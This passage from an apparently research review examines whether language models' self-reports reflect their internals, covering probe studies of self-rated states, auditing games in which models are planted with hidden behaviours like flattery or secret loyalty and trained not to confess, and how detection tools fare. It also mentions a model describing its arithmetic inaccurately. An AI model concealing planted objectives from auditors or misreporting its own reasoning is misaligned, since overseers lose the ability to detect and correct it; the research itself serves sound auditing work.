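These scores only estimate causes, so the researchers also intervened by switching on only the blocks of adapter weights that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer blocks to recover the same share. This is good evidence that their decisions and reports used many of the same weights.

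The measure separates the two groups on average but is unreliable for a single model. The standard deviations were 0.26 for the accurate models and 0.10 for the others, so the groups overlap. If both groups were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen accurate model would have higher similarity than a randomly chosen model from the other group about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues say that high similarity is good evidence of an accurate report, but low similarity is not strong evidence of an inaccurate one.

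The similarity score may also partly reflect how long the underlying model had trained, because every accurate model was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the earlier version. A further experiment avoids this confound by comparing 100 characters within the earlier version alone. Similarity still correlated with report accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38, so similarity accounted for about 4% of the variation in accuracy.

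The researchers knew the true weights in this experiment, but not whether each accurate report was grounded. They suggest that an accurate model with low similarity could be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights through an unrelated process. It could also be a grounded model that the measure failed to detect. A more direct test would be to change the weight on noise in the shared components and check whether the choices and the report change by matching amounts.

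The setting is also narrow, because the preferences were linear and had only five parts. A model's real reasons for an answer may not be so simple. Still, once researchers have validated the method, they could apply it to a report they couldn't read or check, which they couldn't do by comparing reports with behaviour.

### When the question changes the state

Gregor's preferences are stored in the model's weights, so asking about them doesn't alter them, but asking about a passing state might. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) examined this in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for four states, which they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and used them to track those states through 100 ten-turn conversations per model. At every turn, they also asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9.

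The ratings were only very weakly related to the probes' scores from before the question. A rise of one standard deviation in a probe's score was associated with a rise of 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations in the rating, depending on the state. The relationship was stronger for scores taken as the model began its answer, at 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. Over the course of the conversations, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for the same states fell.

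The question itself moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with their values at the start of the model's next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous response moved them just as far. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking disturbs the state being rated.

That conclusion may be too strong. The researchers trained the probes on full responses to ordinary questions, but both rating questions required a single number as the answer. Preparing to write a digit might have shifted the probe's reading without changing anything we would want to call wellbeing. A question that invites an ordinary sentence would help separate these explanations. The researchers also acknowledge that the later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so the probe may partly detect the number the model is about to give. Either way, the rating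 is a poor guide to the probed state before the question.

Martorell and Bianchi also steered the models along the probe directions. This changed the rating in the expected direction for 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings depended on these internal directions. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Models' ratings of themselves were also related almost as strongly to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of the assistant. A wellbeing rating that depends as much on interest as on wellbeing is not grounded in the right way, even though changing the model's internal state would change it.

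These results are compatible with those of Atkinson and colleagues, since a model may be able to report a lasting preference learned from thousands of choices but not a state that varies from turn to turn. Martorell and Bianchi's evidence is also weaker because they did not plant the states during the conversations. Their probes passed two validation tests but are still only a substitute for a known answer.

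### Auditing models with planted behaviours

In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a behaviour or objective in a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) had teams audit a model with a hidden objective to see whether access to its internals and training data helped. Tests on a single model can't show which tools work in general, so later researchers have built larger collections of such models.

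In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They planted the behaviours through example conversations or documents describing them, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An investigator agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

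With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The table shows its success with some of the added tools.

| Added tool | Success |
|---|---|
| A second model writes varied passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
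| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the target's internals. Tools that did helped most on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations.

This doesn't show that the internals lacked the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. It sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence or couldn't form a hypothesis from what it saw. Questioning also has an advantage with these behaviours, since a model that flatters people will often do so in conversation.

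Allowing ten guesses also makes the test lenient. A useful baseline would be an agent that lists ten plausible behaviours without interacting with the model.

### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

A planted case provides a reliable label only if the planting worked. An auditor who finds nothing in a model that rarely shows its planted behaviour may not have made a mistake. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above that of ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven models passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than untrained Llama did, but that is a much easier standard to meet.

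Planting a rule can also damage a model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule about whether to buy a car. The models followed the rule, but reached only 85.7% of the original model's score for chat quality and 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. One had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", even when asked for its reasons.

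The damage affects how well detection methods appear to work. Wang and colleagues retrained the car-buying models with a gentler method that taught the same rules. The logit lens, which turns a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A tool that does badly on a damaged model might therefore do better on a normal one.

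Other side effects make planted behaviours too easy to find. Training on documents about a behaviour can leave traces of the subject in a model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text. A tool could pick up those traces without revealing anything about how the model reaches its answers. The tool might then fail on a behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones to reduce the damage:

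new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

Setting q to 1 keeps the full planted behaviour, and setting it to 0 removes it. A value in between may preserve most of the behaviour while keeping the model closer to normal. The researchers also built more realistic test models, with biases that a medical model might pick up in training. One model is more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Each test case has a matching version without the feature that triggers the bias, so they can confirm that the feature influences the answer.

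This is much closer to the problem of grounding than a model that flatters its users, because a biased diagnosis can still match the reference answer. But the training is still artificial, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help auditors find planted behaviours will help as much with natural ones.

Researchers could test a detector that works on planted cases on natural cases whose basis they have established in other ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is a good candidate. The detector should flag it, because interventions had already shown that the model used a different method from the one it described. But establishing even one such case takes a lot of work, and the cases that researchers manage to explain may be the easiest ones.
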